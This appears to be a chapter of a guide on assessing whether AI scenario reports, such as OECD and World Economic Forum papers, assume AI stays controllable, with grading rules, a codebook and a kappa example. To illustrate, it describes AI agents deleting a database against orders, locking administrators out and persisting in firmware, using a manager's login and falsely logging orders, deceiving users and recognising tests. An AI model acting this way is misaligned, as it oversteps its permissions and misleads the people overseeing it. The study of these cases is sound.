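| 4 | Failure is listed as a risk but happens in no scenario | A text box warns that AI might misplace dangerous cargo. In all four scenarios, the cargo is where it should be. |
| 5 | Failure happens and changes the outcome | An AI system trained to clear the quay quickly stacks flammable cargo beside the fuel depot. A fire closes the port for a month. |

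Only grade 5 documents consider what happens if AI does not stay controllable. Grade 4 documents acknowledge the danger but do not work out how it would affect their plans. Grade 2 documents describe AI that people have given autonomy, but not AI that gains it without permission.

If the supervisor finds the flammable cargo before anything burns, the scenario belongs at grade 3, because the port ends up where it would have been if the AI had worked as intended. Grading each scenario separately and reporting the whole range is best. Otherwise a single fire in the most extreme scenario would give the entire outlook the top grade, even if nothing went wrong in the futures the port is planning for.

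The grades measure what a document covers, not how safe its imagined port is. Passive loss of control can occur even at grade 1, because planners who move the containers themselves may have stopped questioning the AI's advice years ago.

### Searching the text

A word search is a good way to start. The search terms should include synonyms, because a document may discuss loss of control without using that phrase. They should also cover AI acting alone, as well as the three claims in the premise.

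| Subject | Words to search for |
|---|---|
| AI acting alone | autonomous, agent, delegate, unattended, "without human input" |
| Intended behaviour | align, robust, reliable, trustworthy, unintended, deceive |
| Noticing faults | oversight, monitor, audit, review, transparent, "human in the loop" |
| Correcting faults | guardrails, override, shut down, contain, roll back, regain |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects definitions that suggest more terms. A US Senate bill, for example, covers AI that alters "safety constraints without authorization". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

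1. Search the whole document, including annexes, for the stem of each word. "Align" also finds "misalignment".
2. Note what the word means in each sentence, and discard the hits that have nothing to do with controlling AI.
3. Imagine deleting each remaining sentence. Check whether this would change the plot of any scenario, the warning indicators (developments that the authors tell readers to watch for), or the advice.
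4. Read the scenarios in which AI has the most autonomy from beginning to end, even if the search found nothing there.

Counting search terms can rank a less useful sentence above a more useful one. The port's outlook might contain the sentence "Robust guardrails and a human in the loop will keep our AI trustworthy," which has four of the terms but could be deleted without changing anything. It might also contain the sentence "If crane operators override the AI less than once a week, managers should test whether they are still checking its work." That has only one of the terms, but without it the port would lose its only way of spotting complacent operators.

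Counting also misses failures that authors describe in ordinary language. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never used the phrase "loss of control", so the reviewers had to read the scenarios and compare them with published definitions. In one scenario, by Critch and Russell, an AI system that helps people write emails makes them more anxious and quicker to take offence over several years. By the time everyone notices, many deeply distrust each other. The passage Stix and colleagues quote contains none of the words in the table.

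It is just as easy to make the opposite error and read too much into the phrase "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that in other industries it can mean a skidding car, leaked personal data or missing radioactive material. A national risk outlook could therefore use the phrase repeatedly without considering whether an AI system might escape its operators.

### What the authors could have included

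To judge what a foresight document leaves out, a reader needs some idea of what it could have included. The *Playbook* helps because it collects failures that others have already described in detail. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and kept the passages that explained, step by step, how a bad outcome came about. Forty of these scenarios matched at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and 12 of those had outcomes specific enough for the team to estimate an economic cost.

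They then divided failures into three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding system deleted a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible.
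- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

CyberChain Reaction, a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, is an example of the bounded kind. American organisations adopt an AI security system that greatly reduces cyberattacks. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security, treats slow human decisions as a risk, and locks administrators out. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Staff disconnect the affected systems, but the AI persists in backups and in firmware, the software built into devices, so recovery is slow. People notice this fault easily but struggle to correct it, whereas the email assistant's fault is hard to notice.

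Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapting an American government threshold for events of national importance. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations. They concluded that the term "loss of control" should not cover deviations. The lack of deviations may partly reflect their selection, since they looked for works about the implications of future AI progress, and few people write detailed stories about minor mishaps.

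The document's cost estimates are also very rough. The estimate for CyberChain Reaction scales up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States, giving a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The document plots the scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm, but uses the same cost estimate for both, so the graph contains only one measurement. These problems don't matter much to a reader who only wants examples of what can go wrong.

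A more serious limitation is that Stix and colleagues excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain. Their email assistant scenario comes fairly close to passive loss of control, but most of their scenarios are more dramatic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead classifies loss of control by whether regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The "impossible" category includes futures in which humanity survives but remains permanently marginalised, so this classification is better for judging a scenario in which everybody is alive and comfortable but nobody can change course. However, it leaves out smaller failures, which even a cautious ministry could include in an outlook because they have already happened.

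### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rapid pace, or accelerates. The scenarios differ in how AI scores on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every ability.

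Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities develop differently from the rest:

- Progress Stalls: AI as a Narrow Tool, and Simple AI Agents
- Progress Slows: Simple Robots, and Socially-Limited AI
- Progress Continues: Forgetful AI, and Digital-Only AI
- Progress Accelerates: Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), which scores 5 on everything, and Superintelligence, which exceeds 5 on seven of the nine abilities

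The scenarios also include investment, regulation and public opinion, but only as reasons for faster or slower progress. None of the 12 futures differs from the others in whether AI does what people want.

A search for words such as "robust", "controlled" and "aligned" finds many uses, nearly all irrelevant. "Robust" mostly describes skills that still work in unfamiliar surroundings, "controlled" describes tidy factories and laboratories, and "aligned" describes experts who agreed with the paper's assessment. One relevant hit is in an annex, where Hobbs and colleagues list training AI to "align with human preferences" among recent technical advances. Another is a warning that developers' direct edits to a model can have unintended effects that are hard to identify. None of the scenarios depends on either sentence.

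The table shows what people do in each of the four main scenarios. The task lengths are how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that AI completes in at least half of its attempts.

| Scenario | Software task | What people do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review the work | 3 |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | Define tasks, give guidance, review important decisions | 3 |
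| Progress Continues | 24 days | Set high-level directions and limits | 2 |
| Progress Accelerates | Over a month | Collaborate with AI "where necessary" | 2 |

The document includes human review when AI is weak but omits it as AI becomes more autonomous. AI as a Narrow Tool is at grade 1 because its systems cannot string tasks together to pursue a larger objective. In Progress Continues, AI works with great freedom within limits that people set on its behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues do not describe a system that crosses those limits, or anyone responsible for checking whether one has.

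One reason is that they treat failure mostly as a lack of skill. AI still makes things up in Progress Stalls, does so only occasionally in Progress Slows, and is very reliable in Progress Accelerates. Even monitoring and correction are treated largely as the AI's own abilities, under metacognition, which includes a system's capacity to check its own reasoning. This implies that progress will fix the problem, but a more skilful system can also be better at pursuing the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in their training that reward unwanted behaviour.

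The Progress Continues scenario also leaves out anyone to tell the AI's good projects from its bad ones, though someone would have to if the paper's projections are right. In the scenario, AI fails up to half of the software tasks that would take a person 24 days. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be five to ten times shorter, or roughly two and a half to five days. Yet they also describe AI in this scenario completing month-long professional tasks "with high reliability". They call the projections illustrative, so the mismatch may only reflect a loose fit between two methods.

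### Who directs the most capable systems

In Progress Accelerates, AI matches people at most or all cognitive abilities. It can do almost any professional job that people do on a computer, for any length of time, and it keeps learning as it works. It also manages complicated relationships with many people. Robots still lag behind humans in most physical jobs, except robots built for a particular job.

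The systems pursue "broad strategic goals that they can reflect upon and revise if circumstances change". Hobbs and colleagues do not explain who sets these goals or whether anyone can veto a revision. For each of the three slower scenarios, they state what AI typically relies on humans for. For Progress Accelerates, they say only that AI can collaborate with humans where necessary to advance its strategic goals.

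This could describe an ordinary arrangement, like that of a sales director who revises her goals when the market changes but still answers to a board that can dismiss her. It could equally describe a world in which AI answers to no one. People might have given up control passively or, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns, by deliberately releasing highly independent systems. Progress Accelerates rules out neither possibility. It does not establish that people are giving orders, so it would be wrong to call it a story about AI obeying them.

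The two variants contain even less about direction. Hobbs and colleagues define AGI as AI at least as capable as humans on all nine indicators, and suggest it could arise if physical skills catch up with cognitive ones. Superintelligence might come from further breakthroughs by human researchers, from AI that helps with research or does it, or from more data and computing power. It could do what people do, but faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or perform kinds of intellectual tasks that people can't.

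In both variants, people appear as developers or researchers and as a standard of comparison. Nobody directs the systems or tries and fails to direct them. Hobbs and colleagues describe abilities and their causes but no events, so neither variant really fits any of the five grades.

### What the OECD's silence can show

Hobbs and colleagues probably left out autonomy and failures of oversight because they set out to describe capability. They might well have done so even if they doubted that AI would stay controllable, so the omission is only weak evidence that they assumed it would.

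The OECD team's choice of interviewees makes it even more likely that they had heard of the problem. They interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Russell and Bengio had helped write four of the 12 concrete scenarios in the *Playbook*, which were all the detailed failures that Stix and colleagues could find. Russell co-wrote three of the four, including the email assistant, and Bengio co-wrote the other, in which an AI system secretly prepares a pandemic.

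The published interview questions are more revealing than the list of experts. Of the eight questions, one is about how much human interaction AI will need to reach a given level of capability, and another is about when AI with little or no human input might outperform people. None is about whether the systems will do what anyone intended. The experts replied that the amount of human collaboration is partly "a design choice", which is true only of the autonomy that designers grant. Hobbs and colleagues published only a summary of the answers, so Russell or Bengio may have raised control and found it was outside the brief.

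The OECD has considered the problem elsewhere, so the 2026 paper doesn't show that the organisation believes AI will stay under control. According to notes by the OECD (2023), its Strategic Foresight Unit, where Hobbs drafted the 2026 paper, had helped to convene a workshop on emerging AI risks as part of an initiative on existential risks. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024) sets out ten priority risks. A summary, *AI's potential futures*, lists misaligned objectives as one of them and mentions "possible catastrophic consequences".

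Weak evidence would be a poorer excuse for leaving out loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing tests, found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature testing rather than low risk. Hobbs and colleagues were also willing to speculate, since they included AGI and Superintelligence variants that they call speculative.

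Control also bears directly on the paper's subject, the pace of AI progress. The paper discusses how public caution, regulation, falling investment and even a shortage of cooling water might slow AI down. A serious failure of control could do the same, and even the milder faults of GPT-6.1 Astra were enough to stop its release. A scenario in which progress stalls after an accident would have suited the paper's purpose.

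The negation test gives a clearer result than guessing at the beliefs behind the OECD paper. The paper's main advice is that policymakers should consider the full range of possible trajectories. That advice still holds if AI systems stop doing what people intend, so it does not depend on the premise that AI stays controllable, however little the paper contains about failure.

Others who use the scenarios can come to rely on the assumption that AI stays controllable. The OECD offers them as a baseline for analysing the potential impacts of AI, and a labour ministry might use the Progress Continues scenario to decide how many supervisors to keep. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the four scenarios in their international survey, which covers loss of control in a separate chapter. The survey is at grade 4 because it lists loss of control as a risk but includes it in none of the scenarios. A ministry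 that copies only the scenarios will miss that warning.

Changing a capability score is not enough to add the missing failure. Chin and colleagues argue that what humans cannot do matters more than what AI can do. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where an organisation uses a system, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An energy ministry could start with Progress Continues and specify that AI balances the electricity grid, can disconnect whole districts, and needs nobody's approval. It could then borrow another of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, in which AI systems cause longer and longer blackouts to reduce demand and some of them block human intervention. The ministry would then have to work out who could restore the power by hand, which it would not have considered from the nine capability scores alone.

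## All four signs applied to one report

Readers can practise on the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, a short white paper with some evidence that it assumes AI stays controllable and some that it doesn't. The Forum, a Swiss-based organisation that brings together business and political leaders, published it in January 2026 to help companies plan for 2030. The paper draws on consultations with chief strategy officers and other experts. It builds four scenarios on two axes: the pace of AI advancement and workforce readiness (how widely workers have the skills for an economy built around AI).

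| Scenario | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Many jobs disappear, but new ones grow quickly, some of them directing AI agents |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Companies automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment soars |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | People and AI work in teams, and change is gradual |
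| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Gains are patchy, and people in routine jobs lose out |

Page 8 shows which way eight indicators, such as unemployment and wage inequality, would move in each scenario. Pages 14 and 15 list risks, opportunities and advice for each scenario. Page 16 sets out nine "no-regret" strategies, which deserve the closest attention because they are meant to help whichever scenario comes true, so a company can adopt them without deciding which one it expects.

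### Agents that do what companies want

In Supercharged Progress, investment has turned AI "from a tool into a core economic actor" (page 9), but the page still describes AI much like a tool. The quoted sentence is about spending on computing and data, and further down the page AI networks become as central as electricity grids, which have no aims of their own. Workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", which do only what the workers' companies want.

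The starkest sentence is on page 10, in The Age of Displacement, where companies have handed decisions to AI agents "with limited to no oversight from human workers". Quoted alone, those words make the situation sound universal, but talent shortages have pushed only "some businesses" into it. The agents have this autonomy because companies that couldn't find staff gave it to them, not because they took it.

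None of the four narratives includes an AI system that pursues something its operator did not want. Stalled Progress comes closest, with AI applications that are "brittle" (page 13), partly because workers have not adapted to them. A brittle application can break like any other tool, which is a different problem from acting against its operator's wishes.

### Fifteen top risks

The tables on pages 14 and 15 contain 15 "top risks". Eleven are economic, political or environmental, such as strained energy grids, the bursting of an AI bubble, and countries that hoard talent. The other four concern control, oversight or faulty AI:

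- In Supercharged Progress, AI develops faster than businesses and governments can adapt, and one result is "weakening control over AI agents".
- In The Age of Displacement, over-reliance on agents and a lack of oversight increase "systemic risks and cognitive manipulation".
- The same scenario has a shortage of people who can design and oversee AI.
- In Co-Pilot Economy, over-reliance on AI reduces human judgement, which increases the risk from weak models and biases.

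"Weakening control over AI agents" contradicts the controllability premise more directly than anything else in the white paper. It describes a passive loss of control, in which people fall behind without any agent resisting them. Weak and biased models are malfunctions that people may miss because they have stopped thinking for themselves. "Cognitive manipulation" is harder to classify because the white paper doesn't identify the manipulator, which could be a propagandist who uses agents or the agents themselves.

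The authors don't blame every harm on misuse of AI, which they hardly mention. In the narratives, most of the damage comes from job losses, dependence on AI and the concentration of power in a few companies, all of which could happen even if every AI system obeyed perfectly.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), the first paper in the same series, is a plainer case. Its axes are geopolitics and the adoption of technology. *Four Futures* lists "technology misuse" among the risks but never suggests that control over AI might weaken. Much of the paper is about tariffs and energy prices, so this omission is less significant. Still, largely the same team produced both papers, which suggests that someone deliberately added the warning about control to the second one.

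The warning is easily lost in summary. The Forum's own summary of the jobs paper, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, mentions the lack of oversight in The Age of Displacement but leaves out the weakening control in Supercharged Progress.

### Training as a substitute for control

Neither axis covers control. The report defines AI advancement as progress in the "capability and autonomy" of AI (page 6), so the two rise together. This leaves out a world where companies give very capable AI little autonomy, and one where they let mediocre AI run everything. The AI advancement axis also covers only how much autonomy AI has, not whether the agents use it well or badly.

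The indicators have the same gap. One is the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a test with questions about text and images. Another is the share of businesses that are scaling up AI agents, which starts at 23%. A company would count towards that share whether its agents follow instructions or cheat.

The lack of a standard measure would not be a good reason to leave control out of the table. The report includes AI literacy as an indicator while noting that it has no standard global measure, and it describes all the movements in the table as illustrative. An arrow for serious incidents with AI agents would have been no more speculative than the arrows already there.

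*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) has since provided better data. The study covered more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had shared on the social network X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to pursue unwanted goals covertly, or did something related, such as disregarding direct instructions. None was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. People choose what to post, so the figures can't show how common such behaviour is, but they would be enough to draw an arrow.

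Workforce readiness does affect control indirectly, because training affects whether people would notice a fault. In Supercharged Progress, skilled workers supervise the agents, while in The Age of Displacement, skills are scarce and some companies give up supervising. The scenarios imply that a well-trained workforce can supervise as many agents as companies choose to deploy. Yet the authors list weakening control as a risk of Supercharged Progress, the fast-moving scenario with the *better*-trained workforce. They evidently saw that training might not be enough, but the narrative doesn't reflect this.

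### Grading the four scenarios

On the five-grade scale for omissions, a document gets grade 3 if oversight always works in it, grade 4 if it mentions failure only as a listed risk, and grade 5 if a failure changes the outcome it describes.

| Scenario | What the white paper contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Workers oversee agents, and weakening control is a listed risk | 4 |
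| The Age of Displacement | Some companies stop overseeing agents, and lack of oversight is a listed risk | 4, arguably 5 |
| Co-Pilot Economy | People remain in "core loops", and over-reliance is a listed risk | 4 |
| Stalled Progress | Many regulators tighten guardrails, and no failure gets past them | 3 |

The Age of Displacement is a close call. Oversight has failed in its scenario, because some companies have stopped checking what their agents do, but grade 5 also requires that this failure have consequences. The economy does become unstable (page 11), but the causes are outages, restrictions on computing power and lost access to AI networks, all of which make the AI unavailable. While the AI is running, no agent makes a disastrous decision that everyone misses. Governments also struggle with the question of democratic oversight, which the paper leaves unresolved.

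The advice for individual scenarios is uneven too. The authors tell companies to keep human roles "to ensure oversight and control over critical processes" only in The Age of Displacement (page 15). In Supercharged Progress, where weakening control is a top risk, they recommend redesigning businesses around "agentic networks" and "high-autonomy processes" (page 14). The closest they come to a safeguard there is suggesting that companies invest in "AI governance leadership".

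### Three strategies when an agent disobeys

For the negation test, suppose a supermarket chain has an AI agent that orders stock. Managers have told it to use only approved suppliers, but they judge it by how rarely shelves are empty. During a shortage, the agent uses a manager's login to approve a new supplier and records the order as routine.

This is plausible. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and was deceptive to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case if someone applied it. METR relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, so worse cases may exist.

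**"Invest in human-AI collaboration and agentic workflows."** The report predicts that this will increase trust, productivity, adoption and resilience. With the disobedient agent, productivity looks excellent until the new supplier delivers contaminated food. The strategy includes training in "contextual judgement", which might help an employee who happened to check the order. But it doesn't require anyone to check, or give anyone the means to stop the agent, so it depends on the agent doing what the managers intended.

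The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) shows that the strategy is easy to repair. This playbook, written with the consultancy Capgemini, asks companies to name an owner for each agent and to list which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited. Before an agent goes live, staff must test that they can pause it and revoke its access. It also covers deceptive behaviour and a "supervision paradox", in which agents' actions are too complex for people to judge properly. An agentic workflow with these safeguards would still be defensible if some agents disobeyed.

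The playbook came out four months after the jobs paper, but the World Economic Forum had already warned in an earlier report in the same series on agents, *AI Agents in Action* (November 2025), that the gap between experimentation and "mature oversight" was widening. None of the jobs paper's 14 endnotes refers to that report.

**"Strengthen organizational culture and trust in emerging technologies."** The advice to strengthen trust would backfire. Supermarket staff who trust the agent more will check its orders less, so the false record will go unnoticed for longer. The report also recommends ethical guardrails and transparency, but mainly to deal with bias and build accountability and trust. If agents sometimes disobey, a company should want its staff to trust each agent only as far as its track record justifies.

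**"Start small, build fast, scale what works"** mostly holds up as a strategy. Companies run small, controlled experiments, begin where the risk is lowest and learn from failures while they do little damage. A trial in one shop might well have revealed the ordering agent's fault. It might also have missed the fault if no shortage occurred or if the agent recognised that it was being tested. Even so, the strategy gives people some chance to notice and correct a fault before it spreads.

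Most of the other six strategies, such as developing staff and forming partnerships, would be sensible whether or not agents obeyed.

### The defence that it is about jobs

The best defence of the white paper is that it is about jobs, as its title makes clear. Each paper in the series covers one business topic, and the World Economic Forum's next one was about energy. A company that wants to know about dangerous AI can consult other sources.

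A week later, the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies". The report explains that power could shift gradually from people to AI even if AI improves only incrementally, and that companies using agents to develop better agents might stop understanding their own systems. Mark Elsner, who heads the Forum's Global Risks Initiative, is also a named contributor to the jobs paper, so someone involved had almost certainly thought about control.

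This defence explains the choice of axes very well, but it is weaker for the strategies, because control affects the number of jobs. If one worker oversees 200 agents in an eight-hour day, each agent gets 2.4 minutes, and a company with 10,000 agents needs 50 supervisors. If proper supervision took 24 minutes per agent, the same company would need 500. Supervising agents is one of the main new occupations in Supercharged Progress, so how well agents behave could change the employment forecast.

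The World Economic Forum also presents the scenarios as a way to "stress-test assumptions". A company can use them to test its training budget. If it uses them to test a plan to deploy thousands of agents, it will learn what happens when workers lack skills or progress stalls, but not what happens when the agents ignore their instructions.

### The verdict

The white paper treats the three claims in the premise differently.

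| Claim | How the white paper treats it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do what their operators intend | Biases and weak models are listed as a risk, but no agent disobeys, and the advice on agentic workflows depends on obedience | Unstated |
| People notice when they do not | Some companies stop checking in one scenario, with no consequences worked out | Partly varied |
| People can correct them | Weakening control is a listed risk, but nobody tries to correct an agent in any scenario | Unstated, with a warning |

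The axes and indicators almost certainly leave out control, and reading two pages is enough to check. A reader can also fairly safely conclude that the advice on agentic workflows depends on the premise that AI stays controllable. The main reason for doubt is that a careful company might combine this advice with the advice to start small, and add monitoring that the report doesn't mention.

The evidence suggests that the authors themselves were not complacent. In the invented figures used earlier for a short report on jobs, any mention of control divided the odds that the authors took it for granted by four. A reader who started at 50% would move to 20%, before counting the Forum's other publications. Most likely, the authors recognised the danger, listed it under the scenario where it seemed most relevant, and did not carry it over into their general advice.

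### Two checklists, two answers

A mechanical checklist could have produced almost any result. Suppose it asks whether the white paper describes AI only as a tool, blames all harm on misuse, leaves control out of its axes, and never mentions oversight failing. Only the question about the axes gets a yes, so the white paper passes with one sign out of four, and the reader misses the problem with its strategies.

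Now suppose the checklist asks whether agents in the narratives always do what companies want, whether all the harms in those narratives could occur with obedient AI, whether the axes omit control, and whether no scenario has a failure that changes the outcome. All four answers are yes, or three for a reader who gives The Age of Displacement the top grade. This time the authors seem never to have considered whether AI stays controllable, although they list weakening control among their top risks.

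A word search finds no use of the phrase "loss of control". "Control" and its variants appear six times, but only two of these are about people keeping control of AI or of the processes it runs. The others concern companies that own the models, the control of value chains, and "controlled experiments". "Oversight" appears seven times, but never on page 16, among the strategies that companies are supposed to follow in every scenario.

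## Reviewing many scenario sets systematically

Two reasonable checklists gave opposite answers about the same World Economic Forum paper. To find out how often scenario sets assume that AI stays controllable, a reviewer has to write down the rules first and then read dozens of sets by those rules. Otherwise the rules will change from one document to the next, and nobody else will be able to repeat the work.

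Suppose a parliament's research service wants to know how many of the AI scenario sets that governments published between 2024 and 2026 include a failure of control. It must decide where to search, which documents to include, what to count, and how to check whether two reviewers would count the same way.

### Choosing the documents

The sampling frame is the list from which reviewers draw their documents. The research service could list the governments of all OECD countries and search every ministry's website, or it could type "AI scenarios" into a search engine. The search engine is quicker but will mostly return famous scenario sets. Searching for "AI loss of control scenarios" would be worse, because it would select documents for the feature the service wants to count.

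Stix and colleagues chose their 130 works partly because these covered abilities that could help an AI system undermine control, and they added others they came across in their reading. This is a sensible way to gather examples, but it means the 40 loss-of-control scenarios they found can't be used to estimate how common such scenarios are in writing about the future of AI.

Search terms can miss relevant documents and bring in irrelevant ones. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found six names for much the same method, and the most common, "speculative design", doesn't contain the word "scenario". Their search also returned many papers on "scenario-based" testing, where a scenario is a set of conditions that a self-driving car might meet. Of the 436 records they rejected based on the title and abstract, 183 were not about building scenarios of the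 future.

The research service might keep a document if it meets four conditions:

- A national government body wrote or commissioned it, and published it between 2024 and 2026.
- It describes at least two contrasting futures, set three or more years ahead.
- AI plays a substantial part in at least one of them.
- The full text is available, including annexes.

None of these rules mentions risk or control. Requiring documents to "discuss the risks of AI" would exclude the most complacent ones, so the review would underestimate complacency.

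The order of the screening rules matters too. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) collected rules on general-purpose AI from places without a leading AI developer. They looked for provisions on loss of control before asking whether an instrument dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. Asking the second question first tended to exclude broadly worded laws before anyone had reached the relevant clause. The research service could make the same mistake by discarding an energy outlook because its title doesn't mention AI, even though AI runs the grid in one of its scenarios.

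A review should also count a reprinted set of scenarios only once. Bengio and colleagues reprinted the OECD's four scenarios in their international survey, and counting both publications would treat one decision about what to vary as two. The British health department's version of the GO-Science scenarios should have its own entry, with a note of its source, because the department dropped two of the five scenarios and redefined an axis.

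A review will miss some documents however it selects them. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules, because they could not have told an unpublished rule from a nonexistent one. Governments may also keep some scenarios secret, so the research service can report only on the published ones.

### What to count

Reviewers can classify whole documents, single scenarios or passages, and the choice affects how common failures of control appear to be. In the British government's 2026 set, control fails in two of the five scenarios. It fails in none of the OECD's four main scenarios for 2030, and in none of the four in the World Economic Forum's paper on jobs, unless a reader gives The Age of Displacement the top grade. So one of the three documents includes a failure of control, but only 2 of the 13 scenarios (15%) do.

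Documents are a better unit of analysis than scenarios for the research service's question, because planners are meant to use each set as a whole and one team wrote all the scenarios in it. Treating 13 scenarios as 13 independent observations would make the evidence from three teams look stronger than it is.

Copying out passages lets a second reader see exactly which words led to a decision. Schwab and colleagues copied each legal provision word for word, in the original language, and never worked from summaries. But counting passages favours long documents, and an author who repeats one warning in every chapter would seem to have thought more about control than one who builds a whole scenario on it. A practical arrangement is to copy out passages, grade scenarios, and report results by document.

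### A codebook for the four signs

A codebook is a set of written rules for classifying passages, so that different readers classify them the same way. This is a draft codebook for the four signs.

| Sign | Found if | Not found if | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of AI | A person or organisation wanted everything that AI does | AI does at least one thing that nobody wanted | Ignore figures of speech such as "AI will transform retail". The word "agent" settles nothing. |
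| Blame for harm | The document lists harms, and in all of them AI works as intended and people could still correct it | In at least one harm, AI does what neither its developer nor its user intended, or people can no longer correct it | A hijacked agent counts as unintended behaviour, with a note. An "AI accident" without details is unclear. |
| Choice of uncertainties | No axis has an end at which AI does something nobody wanted | At least one axis has such an end | Strength of regulation and public trust don't count. Record failures of control in the stories separately. |
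| Omissions | No scenario reaches grade 5, where a failure changes the outcome | At least one scenario reaches grade 5 | A fault that staff catch before it does harm is grade 3. A failure that appears only in a text box is grade 4. |

Reviewers need three answers besides "found" and "not found". "Unclear" is for wording that supports either answer. "Does not apply" is for a document that lists no harms or has no axes. "Not fully examined" is for a document that is missing an annex or is in a language no reviewer reads well.

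Schwab and colleagues made a similar distinction. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only if a complete search found nothing and an outside expert saw the results and named nothing they had missed. Otherwise they wrote "coverage uncertain". A review of omissions depends heavily on this distinction, because a blank cell in the spreadsheet could mean either that the document omits the topic or that a careless search missed it.

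The codebook also has to define loss of control. Schwab and colleagues' definition covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, systems that resist oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves. Including self-improvement would suit a scenario review badly, since AI could improve itself while people remain in charge. One of the four definitions that Stix and colleagues accepted comes from a US Senate bill and includes AI that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Stricter criteria would probably have left them with fewer than 40 scenarios.

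The signs are only evidence about whether a document assumes that AI stays controllable, and adding them up would turn the review into a mechanical checklist. The codebook should therefore have separate entries for the status of that premise and for the result of the negation test on each main recommendation.

### Two readers and Cohen's kappa

Two people should first try the codebook on a few documents from outside the sample and revise any entries that confuse them. They then finalize the wording and classify the sampled documents without seeing each other's answers. They should calculate their agreement before discussing their answers, since discussion will remove most of the disagreements they want to measure.

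The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of documents to which both readers give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the readers agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each reader gave each answer as many times as they actually did, but assigned the answers to documents at random.

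Suppose two readers of 100 documents record whether each one includes loss of control.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Reader A: no | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

1. The readers agree about 4 + 90 = 94 documents, so observed agreement is 0.94.
2. Each says "yes" to 7% of the documents. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of them and "no" to 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8698.
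3. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0702 ÷ 0.1302, or about 0.54.

The readers agree about 94% of the documents, but they have covered only a little over half the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

### Why rare categories lower kappa

Chance agreement is high in this example because both readers nearly always answer "no". A third reader who answered "no" for all 100 documents without opening them would agree with Reader A on 93, but chance agreement would also be 93%, so the kappa would be 0.

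Suppose instead that loss of control is common. Both readers say "yes" to 47 documents and "no" to 47, and they split the other six evenly as before. Raw agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.88. Readers who answered at random, but said "yes" as often as these readers did, would disagree about 50 documents here and about 13 in the first collection. Six disagreements are therefore a good result when loss of control is common but a mediocre one when it is rare.

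This harshness is partly deserved. In the first collection, ten documents got a "yes" from at least one reader, and the readers agreed on only four of them. The 90 easy cases don't help someone who wants to know *which* documents include loss of control.

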